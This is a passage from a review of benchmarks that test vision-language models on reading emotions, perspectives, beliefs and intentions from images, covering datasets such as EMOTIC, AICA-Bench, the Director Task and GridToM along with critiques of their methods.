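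In six of the nine datasets, the items were still consistent enough with one another to meet the usual minimum for reliability, which suggests that the scores are not random. Higgins and colleagues warn, however, that this measure of reliability is hard to interpret without a factor model that fits. The total score more plausibly reflects a mix of things. One of them may be vocabulary, since the test comes with a glossary for people who don't know words like "despondent". A language model would have a clear advantage in vocabulary.

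The answer key is also open to question. Nobody asked the people in the magazine photographs what they were thinking or feeling. The test's creators chose the words, tried them on small groups and then gave 40 candidate items to 225 people. They kept the 36 items for which at least half the participants chose the intended word and no more than a quarter chose any one of the others. Some items no longer meet these conditions in the newer datasets. Item 10 ("cautious") failed in six of the nine, and item 17 ("doubtful") failed in five. In a study in China, over 60% of participants chose an answer scored as wrong for one item and fewer than 30% chose the official answer, so the researchers changed the key.

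The test has defenders, including Murphy and Hall (2024), who criticised the review in *How a Strong Measurement Validity Review Can Go Astray*. Higgins and colleagues replied with *Why Most Research Based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Is Unsubstantiated and Uninterpretable*. In the test's favour, the 63% figure describes what researchers reported. A study that omits validity evidence does not make the test any worse, and researchers using an established test often rely on earlier validation work. But a test can work well in one group and badly in another, so earlier validation may not carry over. In the Chinese study, for example, a person who gave the locally obvious answer would have lost a point under the original key. This defence is also weaker against the analysis of the nine datasets, which measured the structure of the scores directly.

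The dispute limits what a model's high score can mean. If GPT-4o gets 89%, it usually picks the words that the test's creators chose and that most of their participants agreed with. This is an achievement from so little visual information, and a model that has learned what most viewers would say can outscore most individual viewers. But researchers who aren't sure that a person with 32 points reads minds better than a person with 25 can hardly conclude that a model with 32 points does. A better-structured test would not settle the matter either, because even if its items measured one ability in people, a model might answer them without using that ability.

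### Whole faces

A photograph of the whole face gives a viewer more information than the eyes alone. EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* summarises a study that used NimStim, a set of photographs of people posing expressions. GPT-4o identified 86% of the expressions correctly, Google's Gemini 2.0 Experimental 84%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%. Happy, calm and surprised faces were the easiest. Fear was much harder, and models mistook it for surprise in 36% to 52% of cases.

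In posed pictures, the right answer is the expression the person was asked to make. A model can therefore do well by learning what a typical angry or happy face looks like, but people in everyday life often don't make those faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence and argues that facial movements alone are not a reliable guide to emotion. People often don't scowl when they are angry, and they often scowl for other reasons, such as concentration or a stomach ache. How people express an emotion also varies across cultures and situations, and between people in the same situation.

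Barrett and colleagues accept that people scowl in anger and smile in happiness more often than chance would predict, but argue that this connection is too loose for anyone to infer a particular feeling with confidence from a face alone. GPT-4o's 86% on posed faces therefore measures how well it recognizes conventional expressions, not how accurately it infers feelings.

The argument is a weaker objection to tests of apparent emotion. If observers agree that a scowling man looks angry, "angry" is the right answer to how he looks, even if he is scowling because of a stomach ache. But observers also use the surrounding scene when they can see it.

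### EMOTIC

The EMOTIC dataset (Kosti et al., 2017) consists of photographs of people in everyday surroundings. Many of their faces are small, hidden or turned away, so a viewer has to rely on posture, activity and setting. For example, a child bent over a table could be crying or blowing out candles, and the viewer could tell which by seeing whether there is a cake on the table.

A box marks each person to be judged. *A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context* (Abbas, Umair and Hameed, 2026) used a version of the dataset with 34,320 annotated people, 7,280 of them in the test set. Each person has one or more of 26 labels, such as "happiness", "fear", "engagement", "anticipation" and "yearning". Each person also has numerical scores for valence (how pleasant the emotion is), arousal (how excited the person is) and dominance (how much in control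 the person is).

Several labels may be right for the same person, so researchers usually report mean average precision instead of simple accuracy. For each label, the model ranks all the people in the test set by how likely the label is to apply. Average precision measures how close to the top of that ranking the people who really have the label are, and the overall score is the mean over the 26 labels. Abbas and colleagues trained a system with one network for the person's body and another for the whole picture. It scored 34.5%, close to the 35.5% of an earlier, more complicated system that also used depth and interaction between people.

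Those figures are not comparable with the much higher scores on the Eyes Test. A random ranking gets an average precision roughly equal to the proportion of people who have the label. If 2% of people have a label, guessing scores about 2%, so a system that scores 10% is doing far better than chance. The scores for individual labels are hard to compare with each other for the same reason. Abbas and colleagues' system scored 88.5% for engagement and 80.3% for happiness, but only 3.7% for embarrassment and 10.4% for fear. Embarrassment may be harder to see, but it is also rarer, which automatically lowers its score and leaves the system fewer examples to learn from.

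The gap still makes sense psychologically, because engagement is often visible in what someone is doing, while embarrassment depends on what they think others have noticed about them. Abbas and colleagues suggest that their system lacks information about relationships within the scene, such as what a person is holding or whom they are facing. The system combines one summary of the body with one summary of the picture, and neither explicitly represents who is looking at whom.

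### Weighing the face against the situation

When the face and the situation suggest different emotions, a viewer has to weigh one against the other. Han and Gratch studied this with 100 seven-second videos of people playing a game for lottery tickets. In each round, two players independently chose to split the tickets or try to steal them all, and the video showed one player's reaction to the outcome. Researchers therefore know exactly what the player was reacting to, which they don't for most photographs.

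The researchers had people judge the player's emotion from the face alone, from a description of the game and its outcome alone, and from both. They then compared the judgments based on both with the face-only and situation-only judgments. For the most expressive third of the videos, 82% were closer to the face-only judgments. For the least expressive third, the face and the situation had about equal influence, so people seem to pay more attention to a face when it is more expressive.

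An existing theory, Bayesian cue integration, says that people combine the two judgments as follows:

$$P(e \mid c, f) \propto \frac{P(e \mid f)\,P(e \mid c)}{P(e)}$$

Here $e$ is an emotion, $f$ the face and $c$ the situation, or context. $P(e \mid f)$ is the probability of the emotion judging by the face alone, $P(e \mid c)$ is its probability judging by the situation alone, and $P(e)$ is how common the emotion is in general. Han and Gratch added a weight $w$, which rises from 0.5 for the least expressive faces to 1 for the most expressive:

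$$P(e \mid c, f) \propto \frac{P(e \mid f)^{w}\,P(e \mid c)^{1-w}}{P(e)}$$

In the example of the mother on the platform, suppose joy and sadness are the only options and equally common. Her smile alone makes joy 80% likely, while her son's departure alone makes it 30% likely. The original formula gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for joy and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for sadness, so joy is 63% likely. With the new formula, joy is 57% likely if $w$ is 0.5, 70% if it is 0.75, and 80% if it is 1, when the situation has no effect.

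The weighted formula, called salience adjustment, matched people's judgments better. On a five-point scale from unpleasant to pleasant, the mean squared error fell from 0.199 to 0.108, and the correlation with human judgments rose from 0.74 to 0.87. For basic emotions, the correlation rose only from 0.873 to 0.889, but a measure of the distance between predicted and actual judgments fell by about half, from 0.308 to 0.146.

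Some of this improvement may come from more cautious judgments rather than from expressiveness. When $w$ is 0.5, the new formula weights the face and the situation equally, as the original did, but it gives 57% in the example where the original gave 63%. The combined judgment is more cautious because the two exponents now add up to one instead of two. Fixing $w$ at 0.5 for every video would show how much of the gain is due to caution alone. The researchers also chose the range of $w$ to approximate the pattern in these same 100 videos, so new videos would be a stricter test.

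Han and Gratch also tried the idea on a vision-language model, GPT-4o-mini, using four still frames from each video. When the model was given only the frames, its ratings of pleasantness had a correlation of just 0.20 with the judgments of people who knew the outcome. Adding the outcome of the round produced most of the improvement, raising the correlation to 0.58. The correlation rose to 0.68 when the model was also given a score for the expressiveness of the face and instructions on how to use it.

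The adjustment did not help every system. Combining GPT-4o-mini's reading of the situation with a commercial face-analysis program called Blueskeye reduced the errors slightly but lowered the correlation from 0.65 to 0.62. The videos contained a lot of smiles, and the study measured only what observers thought the players felt, so it doesn't show whether the adjustment brings a model any closer to what the players did feel.

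### AICA-Bench

Recent benchmarks test vision-language models on whole scenes at a much larger scale. *AICA-Bench* (She, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines 8,086 pictures from nine existing datasets, including EMOTIC, and tests 23 models. It distinguishes expressed emotion, which people in the picture show, from evoked emotion, which viewers are likely to feel. For both, the model chooses from a list of emotions.

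Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on understanding emotion, at 68.7, and GPT-4o scored 64.9. These are weighted F1 scores, which fall when a model misses an emotion or sees one that is absent, and which give common emotions more weight. The best models in the study now have successors, which may do better. The main results combine expressed and evoked emotion in one score, so they would not show whether a model was good at predicting how viewers react to a sunset but poor at reading the people watching it.

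About 72% of the errors were what She et al. call intensity errors, where the model correctly chose a pleasant or unpleasant emotion but got the level of arousal wrong. The most common error was calling amusement "contentment" (10.4% of all errors), and calling it "excitement" made up another 9.7%. The other 28% of errors confused pleasant with unpleasant emotions, including some surprising ones such as mistaking disgust for awe.

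Many of the errors in intensity seem forgivable, because people would probably also disagree about whether a picture of a puppy amuses them or makes them content. A human score on the same items would be useful. The researchers had 20 trained annotators remove emotionally ambiguous pictures, but this has the same drawback as in CogBench.

The benchmark also has models explain why a picture evokes a given emotion, and they score higher on this task. LLaVA-1.6-13B, an openly available model, scored 41.8 for understanding but 73.6 for explaining. She et al. take gaps like this as a sign that models rely more on their knowledge of language than on the image. That may be true, but the scores don't establish it, because in the explanation task the model is told the emotion and only has to account for it. The explanations also receive ratings from 1 to 5, which the researchers convert to percentages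 by dividing by 5, so the lowest possible score is 20.

A more careful prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 67.0 to 71.2 and GPT-4o's from 64.4 to 69.8. The researchers divided each picture into regions and had the model list what was in each one, propose three combinations of emotion and intensity, and reject those that the visible details contradicted. A relaxed posture, for example, would count against excitement. When She and colleagues tested the two parts separately on four models, comparing candidate emotions helped every model more than dividing up the picture did. This suggests that the models had often identified enough detail to answer correctly but had chosen a label too quickly. In a separate experiment, covering the faces lowered scores by 11.1%, which shows that the models relied considerably on faces.

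### Building theory of mind into emotion tests

The prompt from She and colleagues concentrates on visible details. In *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) instead ask models to reason about mental states. Their benchmark, HitEmotion, has 24 tasks at three levels: recognising emotions, relating them to a context or target, and explaining their causes or working out what somebody really means, as in sarcasm. Most of the tasks use video, sound or accompanying text.

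The task closest to the tests in this section has 2,000 still images and eight possible emotions, so random guessing would score 12.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.1% and GPT-4o 54.5%. A prompt that led the models step by step from visible cues to a mental state raised these scores to 63.1% and 56.4%. The gains were much larger on some third-level tasks. For example, GPT-4o's score rose from 25.8 to 42.3 on a task that required identifying how and why a speaker's attitude changed during a conversation.

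Reasoning about the minds of the people in a picture might not help much on the still-image task, because its pictures come from EmoSet, a dataset whose labels describe the emotion that a picture evokes in viewers. A model can follow the prompt, correctly work out what the person in the picture feels, and still give the wrong answer. For example, viewers who see a picture of a frightened child might mainly feel sad.

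The prompt seems to do more than make models think for longer. Luo and colleagues found that it worked better than a plain instruction to think step by step, especially when it used terms from theory of mind. But it did not help every model. The score of one small model, VideoLLaMA3-7B, fell from 61.8% to 54.2% on a task about facial expressions, perhaps because a weak model makes more mistakes when it has to produce a longer chain of reasoning.

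The researchers also trained a model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, to reason in this way. They first had it imitate examples of this reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training favours those that earn the highest reward. Its score on the still images rose from 51.6% to 60.9% after the first stage and to 67.6% after the second, which was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the special prompt.

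It is hard to say how much of this improvement is due to theory of mind. Luo and colleagues rewarded the model for four things: following the required format, answering correctly, reasoning consistently, and using mental-state vocabulary. When they added these rewards one at a time, the reward for correct answers raised the average score by six to seven points at each level of the benchmark, the reward for consistency added another two and a half to three and a half, and the reward for vocabulary added less than one. However, the model had already learned to reason about mental states in the first stage of training, so this comparison may understate how much that reasoning contributed. Training the same model on the same pictures with only the correct labels would give a clearer answer.

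## Intention and what another person can see or believe

People can often recognise an intention from everyday knowledge, without working out what the other person sees. If a woman stands at her front door with a shopping bag in each hand and a key between her teeth, almost anyone can tell that she wants to go inside, because they know what keys are for and have seen people come home with shopping. But if she is sitting across a table from the viewer and asks for "the cup on the left", knowing about cups doesn't help much. The viewer has to work out which side is left for her, and whether a teapot hides any of the cups from her.

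A model could be good at inferring goals and bad at perspective-taking. Working out which side is on a woman's left takes level-2 perspective-taking, while judging whether she can see a cup takes only level 1.

### Familiar scenes and unfamiliar viewpoints

In *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested 37 models on understanding people's intentions and working out what another person sees. Their IntentBench has 100 single-picture items based on ambiguous real-world social situations. Their PerspectBench has 241 items adapted from the Three Mountains Task, in which the psychologist Jean Piaget showed children a model of three mountains and asked them to pick the photograph that matched another person's view of it. Four-year-olds typically pick their own view, and children can generally do the task reliably by the age of seven or eight.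 PerspectBench uses three or four cans in place of the mountains and a doll in place of the other person.

Every model beat the 25% chance rate on IntentBench, and GPT-4o came close to the human score. No model beat the 29% chance rate on PerspectBench, where GPT-4o did worse than most of the others. Larger models tended to score higher on intention but not on perspective-taking. Scores on the two tests were almost uncorrelated (0.03), but this is weak evidence that the abilities are independent, because a test that nearly every model fails can't separate better models from worse ones.

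Gao and colleagues explain the gap with two theories of how people understand each other. One holds that people apply general knowledge about minds and behaviour, such as that someone holding a key wants to open something, and the other that they mentally simulate the other person's situation. Gao and colleagues suggest that general knowledge is enough for IntentBench, but that PerspectBench requires the ability to simulate, which the models may lack. They also raise the possibility that models with current architectures cannot acquire this ability.

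But the two tests differ in more than the ability they target. Pictures like those in IntentBench are probably common in training data, while pictures of a doll looking at cans are not. The models may also have had trouble perceiving how the cans were arranged. Gao and colleagues discuss both problems and conclude that the models are "egocentric—but not blind". They largely dismiss the second problem because a model that couldn't perceive the picture would score close to chance, whereas these models scored well below it.

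That argument rules out pure guessing, but not a model that registers that the doll has a different view, can't work out what that view is, and so answers from the only view it has.

*Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2023), an early study, suggests that models also struggle to judge intentions in unfamiliar scenes. It used simple computer-generated pictures. In one task, an astronaut's route across different terrains shows which terrain is hard to cross and which care package is worth the trip. In another, a blue agent pushes or pulls boxes while a red agent tries to reach a star, and the viewer judges whether blue is helping or hindering. The researchers measured how strongly each model's judgments were related to the average human judgment. On the second task, the coefficient was 0.93 for individual people, 0.19 for the best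 model and −0.25 for Claude 3 Opus. But the models also struggled to count the boxes, even though there were never more than three, so their low scores may come from misreading the pictures rather than misjudging intentions.

*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate knowing that another's view differs from working out what they see. In each of its 28 basic items, a card shows a string of characters to the camera while a toy monkey sits on the other side. If the card reads "81", the options for what the monkey sees are "18" (correct), "81" (egocentric, since it repeats the camera's view), "78" and "87". Across 103 models, 9% of answers were correct and 76% were egocentric.

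The researchers then gave 24 of the models two simpler questions about the same pictures. The models averaged 90.4% when asked only whether the monkey's view differed from the camera's. They averaged 26.1%, barely above the 25% chance rate, when they had to rotate the characters with no monkey involved. On the full task they averaged 10.3%. This supports the alternative reading of PerspectBench, since most of these models could tell that the monkey's view was different but couldn't do the rotation.

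Wang and colleagues argue that models also have a separate failure to combine the two skills. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 100% on the first control and 50.5% on the second, but only 33.9% on the full task. However, the answer key does not match the scene they describe, in which the card stands upright and the monkey faces its back. The monkey would see blank paper. The keyed answer, "18", would be correct if the card lay flat on a table between the monkey and the camera. The rotation control does not have this problem, so some of the drop from it to the full task may come from a badly specified question.

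Models can also get some viewpoints right by applying a simple rule instead of rotating the scene. One experiment in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* used overhead pictures of a room with a person facing any direction and a character such as a 6 or 9 on the floor. When asked what the person saw, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 45% of the time if the person faced roughly the same way as the viewer and 57% if they faced roughly the opposite way, but only 28% to 32% at the angles in between. A steady ability to rotate the scene should not produce this dip. The dip fits a rule such as "turn everything around if the person is facing me", which works when the person faces directly toward the viewer but fails when they face sideways.

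### The Director Task

In the Director Task, a participant acts on a request from another person who can't see everything the participant sees. The simplest form requires only level-1 perspective-taking, so a model doesn't have to mentally rotate the scene. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* reports how nine leading models did on twelve scenes adapted from this task and on a second task with moving triangles.

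In one scene, the director faces the model across a table with a small, a medium and a large block on it. A partition hides the large block from the director, who says, "Move the largest block to the right." The model should move the medium block, which is the largest one the director can see. Moving the large block is an egocentric error, because only the model can see it.

The researchers used three separate prompts for each scene. The first asked which blocks the director could see. The second gave the director's instruction and asked which block to move. The third asked both questions in order. They ran each prompt three times, without chain-of-thought (written reasoning before the answer), and counted the majority result. The table shows the number of scenes out of twelve.

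| Model | Correct on what the director sees | Moves the right block | Egocentric errors | Moves the right block in the two-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
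| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 4 |

On average, the models correctly judged what the director could see in 71.3% of cases but moved the right block in only 12.0%. They made the egocentric error in 77.8%. Gemini 3.0 Pro made almost all of the correct moves, and the other eight models moved the right block once in 96 attempts.

The two-step prompt raised the average for the right move to 59.3%, but its effect varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from making the right move in no scenes to making it in twelve. GPT-5.4 still never made the right move, and it correctly said what the director could see in only three scenes, down from ten. The study describes this as reasoning rescuing several models, but the two-step prompt is its only test of reasoning. The improvement could come from the intermediate step the prompt gives a model or from the prompt's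 hint that the director's view matters.

To check whether the models had failed because they misjudged the sizes of the blocks or misunderstood the instruction, the researchers removed the partition in one version and moved the director to the model's side of the table in another. In both versions, the largest block on the table became the right answer. All seven models tested on these versions chose the right letter in at least eleven of the twelve scenes, so they could evidently see which block was largest and follow the instruction. Adding a fourth block made little difference to the original error, but it made the two-step prompt less effective for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, fell from ten right moves to five.

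Twelve scenes are few, but enough to support results this extreme. A model with a true success rate of 25% would get all twelve wrong only about 3% of the time. The shared template is a bigger limitation, because results from such similar scenes may not generalize well to requests in a real kitchen or workshop.

The study also compares the models with people, using the gap between the score for what the director sees and the score for the right move. The gap is 59 percentage points for the models, about 44 for adults in earlier studies, and between 59 and 72 for groups aged roughly 7 to 17. This evidence is weaker because a model can have an adult-sized gap by doing badly on both questions. For example, Kimi K2.6 never moved the right block, but its gap of 42 points is the closest of any model to the adult figure.

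### How models read the director's request

Models released since that study do much better on a similar task, though the wording of the questions has a large effect. Some of the same researchers ran a larger version in September and October 2026, reported in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026). They used 160 scenes with numbered blocks, asked each question five times per scene, and let the models reason at a medium setting before answering.

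When the prompt asked only which block the model would move, GPT-6 Sol chose the right one in 91% of replies and Grok 4.6 in 86%. GPT-5.5, which had scored zero out of twelve in the earlier study, was right 93% of the time. Reasoning is an obvious explanation for that improvement, but the new prompt also spelled out when the director can see a block, and the scenes and labels were different, so these changes could also have contributed.

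The researchers then added the question about what the director could see, as in the two-step prompt. This time the question made most models worse. GPT-6 Sol chose the hidden block in 53% of replies, up from 7%, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 92%, up from 4%. The increase ranged from 12 to 88 percentage points across six GPT models, although they still mostly reported the director's view correctly. Grok 4.6 was unaffected. GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers tested only with the extra question, chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

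Guo, Ren and colleagues think that the extra question changes how a model reads the next one. A model that has just answered a question about the director's view may take "Which number will you move?" to be about its own view. Their evidence for this is good. When the second question was which block the director meant, the extra question raised choices of the hidden block by at most 3.6 points. Changing the wording to "Which number does the director want you to move?" reduced the error by 12 to 76 points on the six GPT models. Qwen3.8-27B, which shows its reasoning, took "the largest block" to mean the largest in its own view in 39% of cases with the extra question and 12% without it. (A model's written reasoning is not necessarily how it reached the answer, but here it agrees with the other results.)

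The error almost disappeared when the prompt said that the director did not know about the hidden blocks and was referring only to visible ones. Fewer than 1% of replies then reported the director's view correctly but still chose the hidden block. In most of their remaining mistakes, the GPT models took "largest" to mean the block with the largest number painted on it, which had nothing to do with anyone's view.

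This makes the earlier failures harder to interpret, but it doesn't account for them. In the first study, the question about the move came in a separate prompt, so no earlier question could have changed how the models interpreted it. The request may still have been ambiguous. When psychologists give the task to people, they make clear that only objects both participants can see are part of the game. A model that isn't told this could reasonably take "the largest block" to mean the largest on the table. Stating the rule in the prompt makes the test fairer, but it also removes part of the inference the task is supposed to measure, which is working out what a speaker means from what the speaker can see.

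### Intentions in moving triangles

The second task in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* uses the Frith-Happé animations, silent clips of about twenty seconds in which two triangles move around. The clips contain almost nothing that makes a scene familiar. In four of the twelve, one triangle persuades, mocks or deceives the other. In four more, one simply chases or follows the other, and in the last four they drift at random. People often describe the first kind in terms of mental states, saying for instance that the big triangle is coaxing the little one out of a box.

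The models described each clip in their own words. Three judge models then gave each description a score from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles and from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the events. (The final scores come from a version of the judge prompt that the researchers corrected after an audit.) On the clips about minds, the nine models averaged 2.31 for intention and 0.94 for fit. In an earlier study with human raters, typical adults averaged 4.3 and 1.7. Treating each pair of scores as a point on a graph, the researchers measured the straight-line distance between them:

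$$d = \sqrt{(4.3 - 2.31)^2 + (1.7 - 0.94)^2} = \sqrt{3.96 + 0.58} = 2.13$$

A group of autistic adults in the earlier study had averaged 2.9 and 0.5, only 0.73 from the models' average. All nine models were closer to this group than to the typical adults. The researchers present this as a description of scores, not a diagnosis, and even the description should be read with care. The intention score accounts for about 87% of the squared distance between the models and typical adults, partly because its scale is longer. The models also attributed less intention than the autistic adults did, but their descriptions fitted the clips better. The comparison therefore mostly shows that the models attributed little intention to the triangles, and it is not evidence that they interpreted the clips as autistic people do.

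The models saw each clip as a single picture rather than as video. The picture contained 16 stills in a four-by-four grid, roughly one for every 1.25 seconds of the clip. A quick nudge or a hesitation, the sort of movement that makes one triangle seem to tease another, could easily fall between two stills. The researchers chose the grid after comparing formats on one Gemini model that could also take video. Descriptions based on the grid received scores about 86% similar to those based on video, but this check used only three clips.

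Numbering the stills from 1 to 16 helped somewhat. Five of the nine models then correctly attributed the most intention to the clips about minds, less to the chases and the least to the random movement, while none did so without the numbers.

The researchers also reversed the order of the stills for four of the models, without telling them. This should have affected the scores of a model that was following the story, because coaxing someone out of a box is different from pushing them back in. But the average intention score on the clips about minds hardly changed (2.65 in the original order and 2.56 in reverse), and the score for fit fell only from 1.08 to 1.06. Even with a single still, the models scored 1.96 for intention. They seem to have based much of their descriptions on how the triangles looked and where they were, and relatively little on the order of events. So we can't tell from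 the low scores whether the models are bad at inferring intentions from motion, because they may never have recovered the motion.

Success on the Director Task did not predict success with the triangles. Gemini 3.0 Pro got every scene in it right, but three models that never moved the right block without the two-step prompt came closer to typical adults on the triangles than Gemini did.

### Beliefs in illustrated stories

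People's beliefs often depend on what they have seen or heard, so tests of belief usually use a story. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts its tests from a booklet of tasks that psychologists use with children. The benchmark has 591 short stories with 844 pictures and 1,976 questions, covering beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge, perception, sarcasm and moral judgment. Each story unfolds over several turns, and the model answers questions in its own words, sometimes with feedback on its previous answer. The model gets credit for a story only if it answers every question correctly.

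In 399 of the stories, the text contains everything the model needs. The other 192 require the picture. This division matters a great deal for the results:

| | Text is enough, no pictures | Text is enough, with pictures | Picture needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.2% | 92.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.7% | 86.5% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
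| People | 76.1% | 81.0% | 52.0% |

The human scores come from only eight volunteers, who each answered questions about 36 stories. Some lost points because their answers were too brief or overlooked details, so the table is weak evidence that the models understand minds better than people do. It is better evidence that the models do much worse when they have to get information from the picture, although the two sets contain different kinds of stories and people also did worse on the second set.

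Scores for intention depend heavily on what a test counts as intention. Claude Opus 4.7 got 95% of the illustrated intention stories right when the text was enough, but 27% when it needed the picture. GPT-5.4 scored 86% and 24%. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an item from the original booklet, in which a girl called Marie asks her father to pack "the big cookie". The kitchen has three cookies, but from where he is standing he can see only the small and medium ones, so he will pack the medium one. This is a version of the Director Task, and it has little in common with recognising what someone wants in a familiar scene.

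Most models predicted that the father would pack the large cookie. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that he had packed the medium one and asked why, both suggested that the large one might be too big for a snack. That is a sensible guess, but it leaves out what he can see. The models may have misread his line of sight in the drawing, or read it correctly and not used it. Asking them separately which cookies he could see would help to show which happened.

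The drawings are a possible source of error. Gemini models wrote and illustrated the stories in CoMMET, and the researchers revised about 567 of the 844 pictures by hand. In about 137 of these, the main problem was something in the wrong place, which can easily change the answer to a question about what someone can see. Three people checked the final versions.

Some stories were difficult even when the text alone was enough to answer the question. In one, a boy called Leo asks his mother for a toy car, then changes his mind and shouts that he wants a robot. She doesn't hear him. The cars are sold out, so she buys a robot instead and tells him that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. The question is why Leo is surprised when he opens the bag. He thinks she heard him, so he took her to mean that the robots had sold out. The most common mistake was to say that Leo believed his mother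 didn't know he had changed his mind. Leo doesn't know that she didn't hear him, so a model that makes this mistake is attributing its own information to Leo, much as a model in the Director Task attributes its own view to the director.

Claude Opus 4.7 got 57% of the stories of this type right without pictures and 29% with them. The drop is only six stories out of 21, but it suggests that illustrations can hurt accuracy as well as help it.

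### True beliefs as a check on false ones

Many tests of belief concentrate on false beliefs, because when a belief is true, a model can answer correctly from the facts alone. If Sally saw someone move her toy, for example, a model can predict where she will look from the toy's location. But if a test includes only false beliefs, a model can get full marks by always answering that the character is mistaken.

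In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) test models with GridToM, a set of 1,296 short videos with matching text. Each video shows two characters moving around a simple map with three rooms. A character behind a closed door can't see what happens elsewhere. Every story has two versions: in one, the main character's door stays open and the character knows what happened, and in the other, a closed door leaves the character with a false belief. The models saw seven stills from each video and chose between two answers to each question. The most informative score is the share of pairs in which a model got both versions right. Guessing independently on each version would give a score of 25%.

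| | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, video and text | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o, video and text | 6.2% | 100% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o, text only | 14.2% | 100% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o, video only | 69.6% | 30.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, video and text | 26.6% | 97.0% | 23.6% |

GPT-4o nearly always treated the character as mistaken, whether the door was open or closed. Without the true-belief stories, it would have appeared to match people. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the usual pattern of false-belief stories and applied it to true-belief stories as well.

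The video-only result shows a different failure. The right answer depends on the door, so a model that ignores the door and gives the same answer to both versions of a story will get exactly one right, and its scores on the two versions will add up to 100%, as GPT-4o's do. The total alone doesn't prove that GPT-4o ignored the door, but it got both versions right in only 5.6% of pairs, so it rarely changed its answer correctly.

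Some models could solve the task from text. Doubao-1.5-Pro, a language model from ByteDance, got every pair right from text alone, while a related Doubao model given both the text and the video got 16.8% right. Because these were different models, the video may not be the reason for the gap. GPT-4o was tested both ways on harder questions about what one character thinks another believes, and it got 39.9% of pairs right from text alone and 5.3% from text and video together. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may well do better, but the pairing would be just as useful for testing them.

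Li, Liu and colleagues also examined the internal signals of two smaller models and found some that distinguished what the main character knew from what had really happened. Strengthening those signals while the models answered raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score for both versions from 23.6% to 31.2%, which is still not far above guessing. The model apparently had some of the information it needed but did not fully use it.

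Such signals need not be specific to minds. A photograph of a room goes out of date when someone moves the furniture, much as a belief about where a toy is goes out of date when someone moves the toy. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied how language models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, answer false-belief questions in text. They found components that track whether any representation differs from the current state of the world, and others that then retrieve the answer. The first group also responds to mismatches that don't involve beliefs, including out-of-date photographs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models have additional machinery for beliefs. Their experiments did not use pictures, but a picture test could make the same comparison by pairing each question about what someone believes with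 one about what an old photograph shows.

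## What caused the scene and what happens next

Some tests require a model to infer what happened before the moment shown in a still image, what will happen after it, or how two visible events are connected. For a picture of a man in a dripping suit beside a swimming pool with a woman laughing behind him, the question could be how he got wet, what he will do next, or whether she is laughing because he fell in.

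Viewers who conclude that the mother's distraction best explains the scene in the Cookie Theft drawing are using abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Predicting what happens next draws on much of the same knowledge but with less evidence, because only past events can leave traces in a picture.

### VisualCOMET

*VisualCOMET* (Park et al., 2020) provides nearly 1.5 million inferences about 59,356 film stills from VCR. In one still, a man in the water clings to a statue. A viewer might infer that his ship sank (before), that he wants to save himself from drowning (intent), and that the water will eventually wash him away (after). Each inference is about a specific person in a specific event, since people in the same scene can have different pasts.

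Crowd workers wrote the inferences in two stages. First, one worker per picture described what people were doing, named a likely location and wrote down what each person intended. Then two workers per event watched short, fast-forwarded clips from either side of the still and added what had happened before and what would happen after. The clips were meant to prevent inferences that are correct but trivial, such as that the person first had to be born.

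However, like the captions that VCR's workers saw, the clips may have led workers to draw on the film's plot in some of their answers. Raters who saw only the still judged 81.4% of the human-written inferences likely. The clips can't be the only reason they rejected the rest, because workers wrote the intents without them and raters accepted just 84.5% of those. People often disagree about what a picture suggests even when nobody has seen the film.

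The researchers then trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to write inferences from a picture, from a human-written description of the event and its location, or from both. Automatic scores compared the wording with the workers' sentences, so a sensible inference could score poorly if no worker had written it. The researchers therefore also asked three people whether each inference was likely, given the picture, and took the majority view. The table shows the percentage of inferences judged likely for 200 pictures.

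| Source of the inference | Before | Intent | After | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with description only | 54.9 | 52.6 | 42.9 | 50.1 |
| Model with picture and description | 63.4 | 63.5 | 56.0 | 61.0 |
| Best model with picture only | 42.9 | 36.8 | 34.8 | 38.2 |
| Human workers | 83.8 | 84.5 | 76.0 | 81.4 |

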